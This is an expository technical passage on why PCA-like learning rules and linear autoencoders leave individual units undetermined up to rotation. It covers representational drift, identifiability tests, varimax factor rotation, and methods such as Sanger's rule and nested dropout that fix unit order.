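The convergence theory describes the same behaviour far from the solution. For the average equation, Tsuzuki and Ohki (2025), in *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices*, report that if C is positive definite and W starts with full rank, the rows of W become orthonormal exponentially fast. From almost every start, they also come to span the principal subspace, provided that λk is larger than λk+1. *A geometric Newton method for Oja's vector field* (2008) gives the exact condition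 for a full-rank start to reach the principal subspace, which is that the initial subspace contains no direction perpendicular to it. Yan, Helmke and Moore (1994), in *Global Analysis of Ojas Flow for Neural Networks*, proved that the averaged weights converge to an equilibrium point from any initial value. These results assume infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the weights can diverge if the learning rate is too large, and Karhunen (1994), in *Stability of Oja's PCA Subspace Rule*, derived the exact conditions under which they stay bounded.

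The equilibrium a network reaches depends on its initial weights. Suppose the two units in the example start with short weight vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other within the plane of x1 and x2. The components along x1 grow faster at first, so both units lean towards the x1 axis. The components along x2 then catch up, and each unit finishes at exactly the angle it started from. Random initial weights therefore leave the units at random angles. Identical initial weights are worse because, as Tsuzuki and Ohki point out, the units then receive identical updates and stay identical. In the example, both would typically end as (0.71, 0, 0), and the network would never learn x2. The units must start with different weights to fill the subspace, but the subspace rule does not require any particular differences.

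The freedom to rotate solutions also causes trouble for numerical methods. Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing it with a linear approximation, works best when solutions are isolated points. *A geometric Newton method for Oja's vector field* shows that the solutions of the subspace equation are never isolated, because each belongs to a continuous family of rotated copies. The paper removes this symmetry by treating all rotated copies of a matrix as a single point.

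### Learning from local signals

Oja's rule for one unit needs only quantities available at the synapse. The subspace rule needs more. The connection from input j to unit i changes by

ηzi(xj − z1W1j − z2W2j − … − zkWkj).

The activities xj and zi are available at the two ends of the connection, but the sum contains the weights from input j to every other unit. No known mechanism gives a synapse direct access to the strengths of synapses on other neurons, so the rule is a poor model of a brain. However, rules that use only local signals can have the same rotational freedom and fail to fix the units, as two alternatives show.

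*A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Neural Network for Linear Subspace Learning* (Pehlevan, Hu and Chklovskii, 2015) starts from similarity matching instead of reconstruction error. This objective favors codes whose dot products match those of the inputs. It penalizes (xᵀx′ − zᵀz′)², summed over all pairs of inputs x and x′ with codes z and z′. The best codes of k units are again projections onto the principal subspace. Rotating all the codes together leaves every dot product zᵀz′ unchanged, so the objective has the same rotational freedom.

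To learn from a stream of data, the network chooses the code of each new input while keeping all earlier codes fixed. After many inputs, the past affects this choice only through running averages of zxᵀ and zzᵀ. Pehlevan and colleagues turn the first average into a matrix W of feedforward weights, from inputs to units, and the second into a matrix M of lateral weights, through which the units inhibit one another. When an input arrives, the activities settle at z = M⁻¹Wx. Each feedforward weight then moves towards the current value of zixj, which is a Hebbian change. Each lateral weight moves towards zizj, an anti-Hebbian change because units that are active together come to inhibit each other more. Every update uses only the connection's strength and the activities at its two ends.

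The rows of M⁻¹W, called neural filters, describe how the units respond to an input once the inhibition has settled. Pehlevan and colleagues show that the filters are orthonormal when the average weight changes are zero, and that this state is stable only if the filters span the principal subspace. Changes that destroy the orthonormality decay, but a small rotation of the filters neither grows nor decays on average. In simulations with 64 inputs and four units, on 40 data sets drawn from one Gaussian distribution, the network learned the subspace faster than two earlier networks with lateral connections.

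Mutual inhibition does not necessarily make the units uncorrelated here. Decorrelation would pick out the principal directions wherever the variances differ, but at rest M only has to equal the covariance matrix of the code, whatever that is. For the aligned code in the example, M is diagonal with entries 9 and 4, and the units do not inhibit each other. For the code turned by 45 degrees, M has 6.5 on the diagonal and 2.5 off it. These units are correlated, but the inhibition matches the correlation, so the weights do not change. One-way inhibition between each pair of units behaves differently because it affects the units unequally.

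The second alternative keeps the plain Hebbian product and multiplies it by one number that the network broadcasts to all synapses. Takuya Isomura and Taro Toyoizumi proposed such an error-gated rule in 2018:

ΔW = ηgzxᵀ, where g is half of ‖x‖² − ‖z‖² minus its average.

When the rows of W are orthonormal, ‖x‖² − ‖z‖² is the squared reconstruction error, so g measures how far the error on this input is above average. In the example, the point (3, 2, 1) has the average error of 1, so the synapses don't change. The point (3, 2, 2) has an error of 4, so g = 1.5 and the synapses strengthen in proportion to their Hebbian products.

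Isomura and Toyoizumi showed that this rule is equivalent to the subspace rule for Gaussian data, but did not derive g from a general principle. Yamada (2026), in *A Frame-Theoretic Criterion for Three-Factor Learning Rules*, supplies a derivation. A frame is a set of vectors that can represent any vector in a space, like a basis, but with more members than necessary. Yamada uses the products xxᵀ, minus their average C, as a frame and expands the desired weight change in it. The coefficient that belongs to each input is the signal the network must broadcast. Such coefficients normally involve the inverse of a large matrix, but for the subspace rule multiplied by C the inverse cancels, and what remains is g. The average change is then

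WC(I − WᵀW)C.

Since C is invertible, this is zero exactly when the subspace rule is at rest. The calculation depends on averages of products of four input coordinates, which the covariance matrix determines for Gaussian data but not in general. Yamada notes that for other data the signal needs a correction that nobody has yet worked out. The rotational freedom does not depend on the Gaussian assumption, because the broadcast signal depends on the code only through its length ‖z‖. A rotation Q does not change this length, so QW follows the error-gated rule whenever W does.

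### A proof of global convergence

The analysis by Pehlevan and colleagues covered small disturbances of weights that had already converged. It left open whether the network reaches such a state from an arbitrary start. Lipshutz and Lipshutz (2026), in *Global stability of a Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network for principal subspace learning*, prove that it does, for the averaged equations and one ratio of learning rates, with the feedforward and lateral weights learning equally fast. The equations are then

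dW/dt = 2M⁻¹WC − 2W and dM/dt = 2M⁻¹WCWᵀM⁻¹ − 2M.

Because the rates are equal, the term containing the data, 2M⁻¹WCWᵀ, cancels when the second equation, multiplied on the right by M, is subtracted from the first, multiplied on the right by Wᵀ. The difference is −2(WWᵀ − M²), and adding its transpose gives the rate of change of WWᵀ − M² as −4 times that matrix. The matrix therefore shrinks as e^(−4t), and the sum of its squared entries as e^(−8t), whatever the covariance of the inputs. When it reaches zero, the filters M⁻¹W are orthonormal, meaning they have unit length and are at right angles to one another. This is the first phase of learning.

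In the second phase, the filters stay nearly orthonormal while the subspace they span turns towards the principal subspace. The feedforward weights approximately follow the gradient of a function whose only stable minima correspond to that subspace. The other equilibria are unstable, and the set of starting points that lead to them has zero volume. This result requires that λk is larger than λk+1 and that M is initially symmetric with positive eigenvalues.

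To check whether a network that learns from one input at a time goes through the same phases, Lipshutz and Lipshutz simulated four inputs with variances 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05 and two units, from 100 random starts. The departure from orthonormality fell as e^(−8t) until about t = 2.5, when sampling noise stopped it falling further. The approach to the principal subspace was slower. The theorem does not cover other ratios of learning rates. Centorrino and colleagues had already settled the limit in which the lateral weights learn infinitely faster, and Lipshutz and Lipshutz conjecture that convergence holds between that limit and equal rates.

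The theorem guarantees that the weights converge to a set of equilibria, but not to a particular one. For every orthogonal Q, replacing W by QW and M by QMQᵀ turns one equilibrium into another. As in the autoencoder with equal weight decay, the set has k(k − 1)/2 dimensions, one angle for each pair of units. Two units have one such angle, and 20 units have 190. Global convergence therefore guarantees the subspace but gives no information about the angles.

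### Units that drift while the subspace stays put

A network that stopped learning would keep the rotation it had reached. But brains keep learning, and neuroscientists who record the same neurons for weeks often find that the neurons' responses change even though the animal's behaviour does not. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in the neural representation of a task that does not tend to reverse and does not affect performance. The decay rates in the table above suggest a mechanism. Noise constantly disturbs the weights in all directions, and the learning rule corrects disturbances that alter the lengths, angles or subspace. It does not correct those that only rotate the code, so they accumulate as a random walk.

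The noise need not come from outside the learning process. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studies networks that have already learned the principal subspace and continue to learn from single inputs. Split an input into its part x∥ within the principal subspace and its part x⊥ outside it. At a solution, the subspace rule changes the weights by

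ΔW = ηWx∥x⊥ᵀ.

An input that lies entirely inside or entirely outside the subspace has no effect. A mixed input such as (3, 2, 1) tilts the units out of the plane, by amounts that average to zero and later decay. While the units are tilted, the next inputs also move them slightly within the plane, and nothing reverses this movement. Steps of size η accumulate for about 1/η inputs before they decay, so a typical tilt is of order √η. Each step within the plane is smaller than the tilt by a factor of η, so it is of order η^(3/2). These steps form a random walk, whose speed depends on the square of the step size and is therefore proportional to η³.

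Suppose the data have variance 1 along k directions and a much smaller variance v along the remaining m − k directions, which the network ignores. The similarity between a stimulus's present code and its original code then declines at a rate of about

η³v²(k − 1)(m − k)/8

per input. Pashakhanloo simulated 50 inputs and 30 units with η = 0.025. For v = 0.1, the formula gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the cosine similarity would take roughly 90,000 inputs to fall to 37% of its initial value. Raising the number of inputs to 80, which leaves 50 ignored directions instead of 20, made the drift faster, as the formula predicts. The similarity-matching network drifts at the same rate on these data, and a linear autoencoder at a quarter of it. Stimuli to which the units barely respond thus determine how quickly the units change their responses to everything else.

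Pashakhanloo also tested the theory on MNIST digits reduced to their top 20 principal components. As the number of units increased, the drift first became faster, because there were more ways to rotate, and then slower, because fewer directions remained outside the subspace. With 20 units, no directions remained outside it and the drift stopped. Random changes in the synapses can also cause drift. If this noise adds an independent Gaussian change of variance ησ² to every weight at each step, it contributes ησ²(k − 1)/4 to the rate of drift, and this contribution always grows with the number of units, k. An experimenter could distinguish the two sources of drift by varying the amount of irrelevant stimulation, for instance with distracting odours, but Pashakhanloo found no study that had done this. The formulas hold only for linear networks, although a simulated nonlinear network with ten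 hidden units also drifted faster when its irrelevant inputs varied more.

Qin, Farashahi and colleagues studied synaptic noise in the similarity-matching network in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models* (2023). Their linear network had three units and ten inputs, with input variances of 4.5, 3.5 and 1 along the top three principal directions and 0.01 along the rest. Over 50,000 steps, each unit's response to a fixed stimulus wandered widely and often changed sign, but the dot products between the codes of different stimuli hardly changed, because the codes rotated together like a rigid body. The speed of rotation was proportional to the sum of 1/λi² over the three retained directions, where λi is the variance along direction i. The direction with variance 1 contributes about 88% of that sum.

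Such a rotation can cause errors in a decoder that does not adjust to it. Suppose another brain area has learned to decode the aligned code of the running example, and the units then rotate by 45 degrees. The point (3, 2, 1) produces the code (0.71, 3.54), which the old decoder reconstructs as (0.71, 3.54, 0) instead of (3, 2, 0). For behaviour to stay stable, the decoder would have to keep learning too, or use only quantities that rotation preserves, such as dot products.

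To compare their model with recordings, Qin and colleagues used units whose activity cannot be negative. This constraint rules out arbitrary rotations of the code, and each unit develops a receptive field, responding to a limited range of stimuli. Many arrangements of these fields are still equally good, and synaptic noise moves the network among them. The model's inputs imitated grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions, and its outputs behaved like place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. In both the model and recordings from the hippocampus of mice running along a familiar track, individual place fields moved while the similarity between the population's responses to different positions remained stable.

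The more specific test concerned pairs of cells. In data from 13 mice, place fields that were close together tended to shift in the same direction from one day to the next, and fields far apart in opposite directions. The model reproduced this pattern. The result rules out independent wandering, which would leave the shifts of two fields uncorrelated, but other mechanisms that preserve the similarities between responses could produce the same correlations. The speed of the drift is weaker evidence, because Qin and colleagues chose the learning rate to match it.

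Noise alone does not produce lasting drift. Qin and colleagues also added it to a network that performs PCA proper, whose solution has no rotational freedom, and the representation stayed stable. In the visual cortex of mice, Hebbian learning may likewise stabilize the tuning of single neurons. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that the stripe angle each neuron prefers drifts slowly over weeks, and that restricting what the mice saw to a narrow range of angles biased the direction of the drift. In the paper's network model, random synaptic changes cause most of the drift, and Hebbian learning from normal visual experience counteracts it. The subspace rule could not counteract a rotation of the code, because it exerts no restoring force in that direction.

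## How to test whether an objective can determine individual units

The linear autoencoder and the subspace rule both leave their units undetermined because neither depends on how the code is rotated. Before training a network on any objective, one can look for changes to the code that leave the objective the same. After training, one can check whether repeated runs produce the same units.

### The test on paper

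The test starts with the full training objective, including penalties, added noise and constraints that appear only in the training code. We then replace the code z by Gz and let the decoder undo the change, so that W1 becomes GW1 and W2 becomes W2G⁻¹. Finally, we recompute the objective and find the matrices G that leave it the same for all weights.

Some objectives have no decoder. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on the dot products between its outputs. Rotating W1 alone changes every output but not the loss. Similarity matching has this kind of symmetry.

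The test should compare the objective's total value, because changes in individual terms can cancel. Rotating the aligned code of the running example by 45 degrees changes the variances from 9 and 4 to 6.5 and 6.5. Their sum is 13 in both cases, so a penalty on the sum cannot favour either code. A penalty that counts unit 1's variance twice depends on the rotation, because it is 22 for the aligned code and 19.5 for the rotated one.

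The test should use the objective's average over the data, not its value for each input. Zhao and colleagues distinguish symmetries that hold for every input from those that hold only on average over a distribution. For example, the sum of the fourth powers of the activities is 16 for the code (2, 0) and 8 after that code is rotated by 45 degrees. But if the activities are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the average is 3 per unit at every angle, so rotating the code does not improve this term when training on such data.

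Finding a symmetry proves that the objective leaves something undetermined, but failing to find one does not prove that it determines the units, because a symmetry may have been missed. Zhao and colleagues call a set of symmetries complete if it connects any two settings of the weights that give the same function. Their example of an incomplete set uses a rectified linear unit, which outputs ax + b when that is positive and zero otherwise. The known symmetries of such units are reordering and positive rescaling. The weights (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) both give an output of zero for every x, but no rescaling turns one pair into the other. Showing that an objective determines the units therefore requires proving that its minima differ only by the stated symmetries.

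### What one may say about a unit

The possible outcomes form a ladder. The examples on the lower three rungs need further assumptions about the data.

| Changes that leave the objective the same | Example | What one may say about a single unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any invertible map | Reconstruction error alone | It responds to some direction in the subspace. Its direction, its scale and its correlations with other units are arbitrary. |
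| Rotation and reflection | Reconstruction error with equal weight decay | Its direction is still arbitrary, although the lengths of the codes and the angles between them are not. |
| Order and scale, including sign | Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent activities | It measures one particular quantity. Its index, its sign and the size of its activity carry no information. |
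| Order and sign | Varimax rotation of components with variance 1 | The size of its activity is meaningful too. |
| Sign alone | Reconstruction error with unequal weight decay | Unit 3 measures the third quantity in a definite order. |

The rungs rank outcomes by what one can say about a unit, and a lower rung can allow changes that a higher one forbids. For instance, the third allows stretching, but the second does not. The step from the second rung to the third is the decisive one for single units. Kanavati and colleagues call a linear transformation identifiable only if no rotation remains.

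An objective can determine some units in a network more fully than others. For example, if the second and third principal directions have equal variances and the first has a larger one, an objective that favours principal directions determines unit 1 but leaves units 2 and 3 free to rotate together. In nonlinear networks, each unit can also be an invertible but curved function of one quantity. Higher activity then always means more of the quantity (or always less), but twice the activity need not mean twice the quantity.

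### The argument and three objections

Let J be an objective for which J(QW1, W2Qᵀ) = J(W1, W2) for every orthogonal Q, and suppose that W1 and W2 minimize it. The rotated weights give the same value of J, and no weights give a lower one, so the rotated weights are a minimum as well. If w1, …, wk are the rows of W1, the first row of QW1 is

q1w1 + q2w2 + … + qkwk,

where q1, …, qk can be any numbers whose squares add up to 1. Unit 1 can have any of these weight vectors at a minimum, so the fact that a network minimizes J does not explain why its unit 1 has one of them rather than another.

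Even if the objective does not determine individual units, a trained network has particular weights, which the starting weights or the optimizer must have selected. Sometimes that selection is the right explanation for the units. Adam, for example, does not treat all rotations equally. But if neither the optimizer nor the distribution of starting weights favours any rotation, as with plain gradient descent from Gaussian weights of equal variance, the choice is random. The starting weights then explain why one network has a particular unit, but not why networks of its type should have such units. A unit can also align with a principal direction by chance. With two units trained by the subspace rule, unit 1 lands within 10 degrees of one of the two principal directions 22% of the time. With three units and three directions, the figure is below 5%.

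PCA can determine unique axes because it adds requirements that the reconstruction error lacks. If the units' weight vectors must be orthogonal and their activities uncorrelated, only the principal directions remain, and sorting them by variance fixes their order. Neither orthogonal weight vectors nor uncorrelated activities are enough alone. Turning the code by 45 degrees keeps the weight vectors orthogonal but gives the activities a covariance of 2.5. Rescaling x1 and x2 to variance 1 and then turning by 45 degrees keeps the activities uncorrelated, but the weight vectors are no longer orthogonal. Even together, the two requirements don't determine the axes among directions with equal variances.

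A third reply, which is correct, is that the objective still explains a great deal. Two sets of codes have the same dot products if and only if an orthogonal transformation turns one set into the other. So an objective with full rotational freedom can determine all the dot products between codes, and whatever follows from them, but nothing more about the codes. The subspace, the reconstructions and the similarities between inputs can all be predictions of such an objective. If any invertible map is a symmetry, the objective doesn't determine the dot products either. For example, the code for the point (3, 2, 1) has squared length 13 in the aligned network and 34 in the sheared one.

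### When the data cannot determine the units either

A better objective might seem to be the remedy, but for Gaussian data it may not help. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, describe how data could arise from k hidden variables:

x = W2z + noise.

The hidden variables z are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every input coordinate. The data are then Gaussian with covariance matrix W2W2ᵀ + σ²I. Replacing W2 by W2Q leaves this matrix unchanged, because W2QQᵀW2ᵀ = W2W2ᵀ.

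Tipping and Bishop show that the decoder under which the observed data are most probable is

W2 = U(Λ − σ²I)^(1/2)Q,

where the columns of U are the first k principal directions, Λ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, σ² is the average of the discarded eigenvalues and Q is any orthogonal matrix. They set Q to the identity for simplicity, and note that when an iterative algorithm fits the model, Q is arbitrary. Their count of the model's free parameters, mk + 1 − k(k − 1)/2, subtracts one for each angle of rotation.

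In the running example only the eigenvalue 1 is discarded, so σ² = 1. When Q is the identity, the decoder's columns are (2.83, 0, 0) and (0, 1.73, 0). When Q is a 45-degree rotation, they are (2, −1.22, 0) and (2, 1.22, 0). Both decoders give the data the covariance matrix diag(9, 4, 1). Since this matrix determines a centred Gaussian distribution, both decoders predict the same distribution of data, and no objective or amount of data could distinguish them.

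PCA can still find the principal directions, because the variances 9 and 4 differ. But a large variance along x1 does not show that one hidden variable acts along x1, since two equally strong causes, each affecting both coordinates, could produce the same cloud. PCA describes the shape of the cloud, and interpreting its axes as causes requires a further assumption.

Equal variances cause a different problem. Tipping and Bishop consider eigenvalues of 2, 1 and 1 with two hidden variables. The noise variance is then 1, so the noise alone accounts for the variance in the second and third directions. The best decoder therefore represents only the first direction, and the second hidden variable contributes nothing.

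### Factor rotation

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1930s. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) illustrates it with an exam. Suppose two numbers per student summarize the scores on many questions well. An analyst would like one number to represent linguistic ability and the other mathematical ability, but rotated axes fit the scores equally well. Charles Spearman and others objected that the choice of axes was therefore meaningless. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well when the hidden variables, called factors, are Gaussian. Factor analysis allows each measurement its own noise variance, so it generally finds a different subspace from PCA, but it has the same rotational freedom.

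Louis Leon Thurstone, who developed the method, proposed choosing the axes that make as many entries of the factor matrix as possible equal to zero. He called the result simple structure, and recalled that the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He checked a solution by plotting every pair of factors against each other, which takes k(k − 1)/2 diagrams for k factors. In a convincing solution, most points lie near the origin or along two streaks that coincide with the axes. Thurstone wrote that a diagram whose points fill a circle evenly "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

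Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion of 1958 turned this search into a calculation. For orthonormal components it amounts to choosing the rotation that makes the sum of the fourth powers of all the entries as large as possible. In the published version of their paper, Rohe and Zeng (2023) show why this favours zeros. For a single point (x1, x2) at distance 1 from the origin,

x1⁴ + x2⁴ = 1 − 2x1²x2²,

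which is largest when one coordinate is zero. With k factors there are k!·2ᵏ equally good solutions, or eight for two factors, but they differ only in order and sign.

Whether these axes correspond to anything real depends on the distribution of the factors. Suppose that two factors z1 and z2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let κ1 and κ2 be the averages of their fourth powers. For variables scaled in this way, that average is the kurtosis. It is 3 for a Gaussian and typically larger for a distribution that produces many values near zero and a few extreme ones. If the axes are at an angle θ to the factors, the two coordinates have fourth powers that average, in total,

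6 + (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)(κ1 + κ2 − 6).

For Gaussian factors the second term vanishes and the angle has no effect. If both kurtoses are 6, the total is 12 when the axes match the factors and 9 when they are 45 degrees off, so varimax finds the factors. If both are 1.8, as for uniform distributions, the total is 3.6 when the axes match and 4.8 at 45 degrees, so varimax picks axes that mix the factors equally.

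Rohe and Zeng prove the general result that, with unlimited data, varimax recovers independent factors up to order and sign if each has a kurtosis above 3. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. For instance, a factor that is present in one case out of ten has a kurtosis of 8.1. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was also checking, without knowing it, that the data could determine the axes.

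In one application, Rohe and Zeng analysed citations among 22,688 academic journals. The rotated factors corresponded to disciplines such as medicine, biology and mathematics, and using more factors gave finer divisions such as pure and applied mathematics. No independent list of the true factors exists for comparison, but the streaks were visible in the plots before rotation. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines harder cases, in which the number of factors grows or their kurtosis approaches 3. It derives conditions under which varimax works or fails, but does not determine the exact boundary between them.

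The invariance argument still holds when the factors are sparse. Rotating them leaves the fit unchanged, so a network trained only on reconstruction error would not find the individual factors.

### The test by experiment

An experiment should score the subspace and the units separately. Bao and colleagues define a distance for each. Let U have the first k principal directions a1, …, ak as its columns, and let V have the left singular vectors of the decoder as its columns. The subspace distance is

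1 − (1/k) tr(UUᵀVVᵀ),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. It is 0 if the decoder spans the principal subspace and 1 if the two subspaces are perpendicular.

The alignment distance compares each of the k principal directions with the decoder column closest to it. It is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angles between them. For the code turned by 45 degrees, each direction makes a 45-degree angle with both columns, so every squared cosine is 0.5.

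| Code | Subspace distance | Alignment distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 0 | 0 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sheared | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong plane | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second and fourth codes have the same alignment distance, but only one has learned the right plane, so the subspace distance is needed to tell them apart. The alignment distance also ignores the order, scale and sign of the units, so it cannot show whether a network has reached the last rung of the ladder.

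An alignment distance is hard to interpret without knowing the distance expected by chance. An orthonormal decoder rotated at random within the correct subspace has an average distance of about 0.18 with two units and about 0.75 with 20. A distance of 0.2 is therefore close to the chance average for two units, but strong evidence of alignment for 20.

The test is to train several networks from different random starting weights and on different samples of the data. If both distances are close to zero every time, something in the training determines the units. If only the subspace distance is close to zero, training determines the subspace but not the units. Bao and colleagues found this second pattern on MNIST digits with 20 units and equal weight decay. When there are no reference axes, one can measure both distances between pairs of trained networks.

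The test needs new samples because agreement on a single data set can be an artefact. As Kanavati and colleagues note, directions with equal variance in theory rarely have exactly equal variance in a sample, so PCA software may return the same meaningless axes every time it runs on that sample. Another check is to rotate the code of a trained network, compensate in the decoder and resume training. If the units return to their old directions, the objective or the optimizer must favour those directions. If the units stay where they are, the result is consistent with rotational freedom, though a very weak preference could look the same for a long time.

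### Scores that mislead

Researchers who generate artificial data know the true factors and can compare them with the units directly. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the common scores for this comparison in *Who Guards the Guardians?* The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one unit and averages the strength of their correlations. R² measures how well a combination of all the units predicts each factor. DCI-D, a measure of disentanglement, also trains a predictor, then measures whether each unit matters for only one factor. Of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. Joshi and colleagues computed the units' values by formula instead of training networks, so any error had to come from the score itself.

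R² with a linear predictor has the same limitation as the linear fits between models and brains, because the aligned, turned and sheared codes of the running example all get a perfect score.

MCC falls when units mix factors, but correlation between the factors can hide the mixing by raising the score. Suppose each of two units adds half of the other factor to its own. If the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the same code scores 0.99. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of mixed codes approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors becomes perfect. DCI-D errs in the opposite direction, giving mixed codes scores so close to zero that they look as if they had lost all the information.

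MCC also doesn't penalize omitted factors, because it counts only matched pairs. A code that keeps only one of ten factors still scores 1. Extra units can inflate DCI-D. For a code that mixes all the factors linearly, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the units were no less mixed.

Small samples also inflate scores. In one test with half as many units as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, because with enough units some will match each factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable when there is more than one unit for every ten samples. This threshold is only a rough guide, because they also estimate that the chance level grows roughly as √(2 log k / n) for k units and n samples. That is about 0.24 for 4,096 units and 300 samples, even though there are far more units than samples.

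They therefore recommend also scoring a random code with the same numbers of units, factors and samples. Another possible comparison, based on the invariance argument, is to rotate the trained code at random and score it again. If the score hardly falls, it was not measuring anything about the individual units.

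## Fixing the units by treating them unequally

Rotating the units within the principal subspace carries no penalty under the subspace rule or equal weight decay because the units are interchangeable. A designer can remove this freedom by ranking the units, cutting them off in a set order during training, or giving each one a different weight penalty. Each of these methods makes unit 1 settle on the first principal direction, unit 2 on the second, and so on. The methods differ greatly in how long the units take to settle, and this delay can't be seen in the reconstruction error.

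### Units with a rank

Oja's rule gives a single unit a definite direction. The freedom appeared when every unit learned from the part of the input that all the units together left unexplained. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, changed what each unit subtracts. Under the generalized Hebbian algorithm, or Sanger's rule, unit i subtracts its own contribution and those of the units before it, but not those of the units after it:

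Δwi = ηzi(x − z1w1 − z2w2 − … − ziwi).

Unit 1 therefore follows Oja's rule as if it were alone, and unit 2 applies the same rule to what unit 1 leaves over.

The code turned by 45 degrees shows the difference. Its weight vectors are w1 = (0.71, −0.71, 0) and w2 = (0.71, 0.71, 0), and its activities have variances of 6.5 and a covariance of 2.5. Multiplying w1 by the covariance matrix gives Cw1 = 6.5w1 + 2.5w2. Unit 1 subtracts only its own part, 6.5w1, so on average

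dw1/dt = 2.5w2.

Unit 1's weights move towards those of unit 2 at a rate equal to the covariance of the two activities, which turns them towards the x1 axis. Unit 2 subtracts both parts of Cw2 = 6.5w2 + 2.5w1, so it does not move at first. Once unit 1 has reached x1, the data no longer reinforce unit 2's weight from x1, and the leak in Oja's rule shrinks that weight until unit 2 represents x2 alone. The subspace rule, by contrast, leaves the turned code unchanged.

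Near the aligned code in this example, Sanger's rule keeps four of the subspace rule's six decay rates. It replaces the other two, 13 for shears and 0 for rotations, with 5 and 4. All six rates are now positive, so every small change decays.

Sanger proves convergence one unit at a time. Once the first i − 1 units have converged to their principal directions, subtracting them cancels the growth of wi along those directions, so the leak shrinks those components of wi to zero. The ratio of the component along a later direction j to the component along direction i changes as e^((λj − λi)t), which also goes to zero because λj < λi. So wi converges to ai or −ai, with length one. The proof covers almost every random start, provided that the eigenvalues are distinct and positive and the learning rate shrinks suitably, for example as 1/t. Other researchers had used nearly the same algorithm since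 1978 without proving that it reaches the eigenvectors.

The rule was also a practical way to do PCA on large inputs. With 4,000 inputs, the covariance matrix has 16 million entries. A network with 16 units avoids computing it and needs only 64,000 products of inputs with activities and 256 products of activities with each other. The ordering also helps in choosing the size of the network, because one can stop adding units when the variance of the latest one falls below a threshold.

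One-way inhibition can produce the same ranking. In the APEX network, which Sun-Yuan Kung and Konstantinos Diamantaras introduced in 1990, each unit inhibits the units after it and receives no inhibition from them. With two units, the second has activity z2 = w2ᵀx − az1, where a is the strength of the inhibition. The weights w2 follow Oja's rule, and the inhibition changes by

Δa = ηz2(z1 − az2).

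Suppose unit 1 has learned x1, while unit 2 has the weights (0.71, 0.71, 0) and receives no inhibition from unit 1 (a = 0). The two activities are correlated, so the inhibition grows until it cancels the part of z2 that comes from x1. The Hebbian term then no longer maintains unit 2's weight from x1, so the leak shrinks this weight, and the inhibition shrinks with it. Unit 2 ends up representing x2, with a back at 0. The mutual inhibition in the similarity-matching network does not separate the units in this way.

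### Units that training can cut off

Ordinary dropout switches off each unit independently at random during training. Nested dropout, which Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) introduced in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, removes units only from the end of the list. At each step, it draws a random cut-off b, keeps units 1 to b and sets the rest to zero, and the network must reconstruct the input from what is left. Unit 1 is always kept, and when b is 1 it is the only unit available for the reconstruction.

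In the running example, both cut-offs are equally likely. In the aligned code, unit 1 alone captures a variance of 9 and leaves an error of 5, while both units together leave an error of 1, so the expected loss is 3. In the turned code, unit 1 captures only 6.5 and leaves 7.5, while both units together still leave 1, so the expected loss is 4.25. At an angle θ to the principal directions, the expected loss is 3 + 2.5 sin²θ, so turning the units towards those directions always lowers it.

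Each cut-off b gives the same problem as an ordinary linear autoencoder with b units. The aligned code solves all k of these problems, so any code that minimizes their average error must also solve every one of them. For b = 1, this forces unit 1's encoder and decoder weights to lie along a1. For b = 2, the weights must have the form GUᵀ and UG⁻¹. Unit 1's weights already fix the first row of G and the first column of G⁻¹, so G must be diagonal and unit 2 must lie along a2. The same reasoning applies to each later unit. Ordering the units does not increase the full code's error, because any code that minimizes the average error also minimizes the error of the full code. Only the scale of each unit remains undetermined, and Rippel and colleagues fix it, up to sign, by requiring orthonormal decoder columns.

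Every cut-off must have a positive probability. If the cut never falls between two neighbouring units, the network always keeps or drops them together, and they can mix freely. Rippel and colleagues use a geometric distribution, in which each further cut-off is less likely than the last by a constant factor. Later units therefore learn slowly. In a network with 100 units and a factor of 0.9, training keeps the last unit in only about three of every 100,000 draws. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each unit once it has converged and continues with the next. In *Variational Nested Dropout*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021) instead learn the distribution of cut-offs during training.

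Rippel and colleagues wanted ordered codes mainly so that they could shorten them. They gave each of a million images a 2,048-bit code and searched the codes by comparing the leading bits first, which took about 200 microseconds per query. This requires early units to carry more information than later ones, whether or not people can interpret them. Researchers have since used a similar method to order the units of sparse autoencoders.

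Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, object that earlier methods for finding exact eigenvectors, including APEX, depend on special network structures or optimizers. They wanted a loss that any optimizer could minimize in an ordinary linear autoencoder. Their loss adds up k reconstruction errors, the ith of which uses only the first i units. This sum is k times the average nested dropout loss when all cut-offs are equally likely, and it requires no random draws. The aligned and turned codes therefore have losses of 6 and 8.5.

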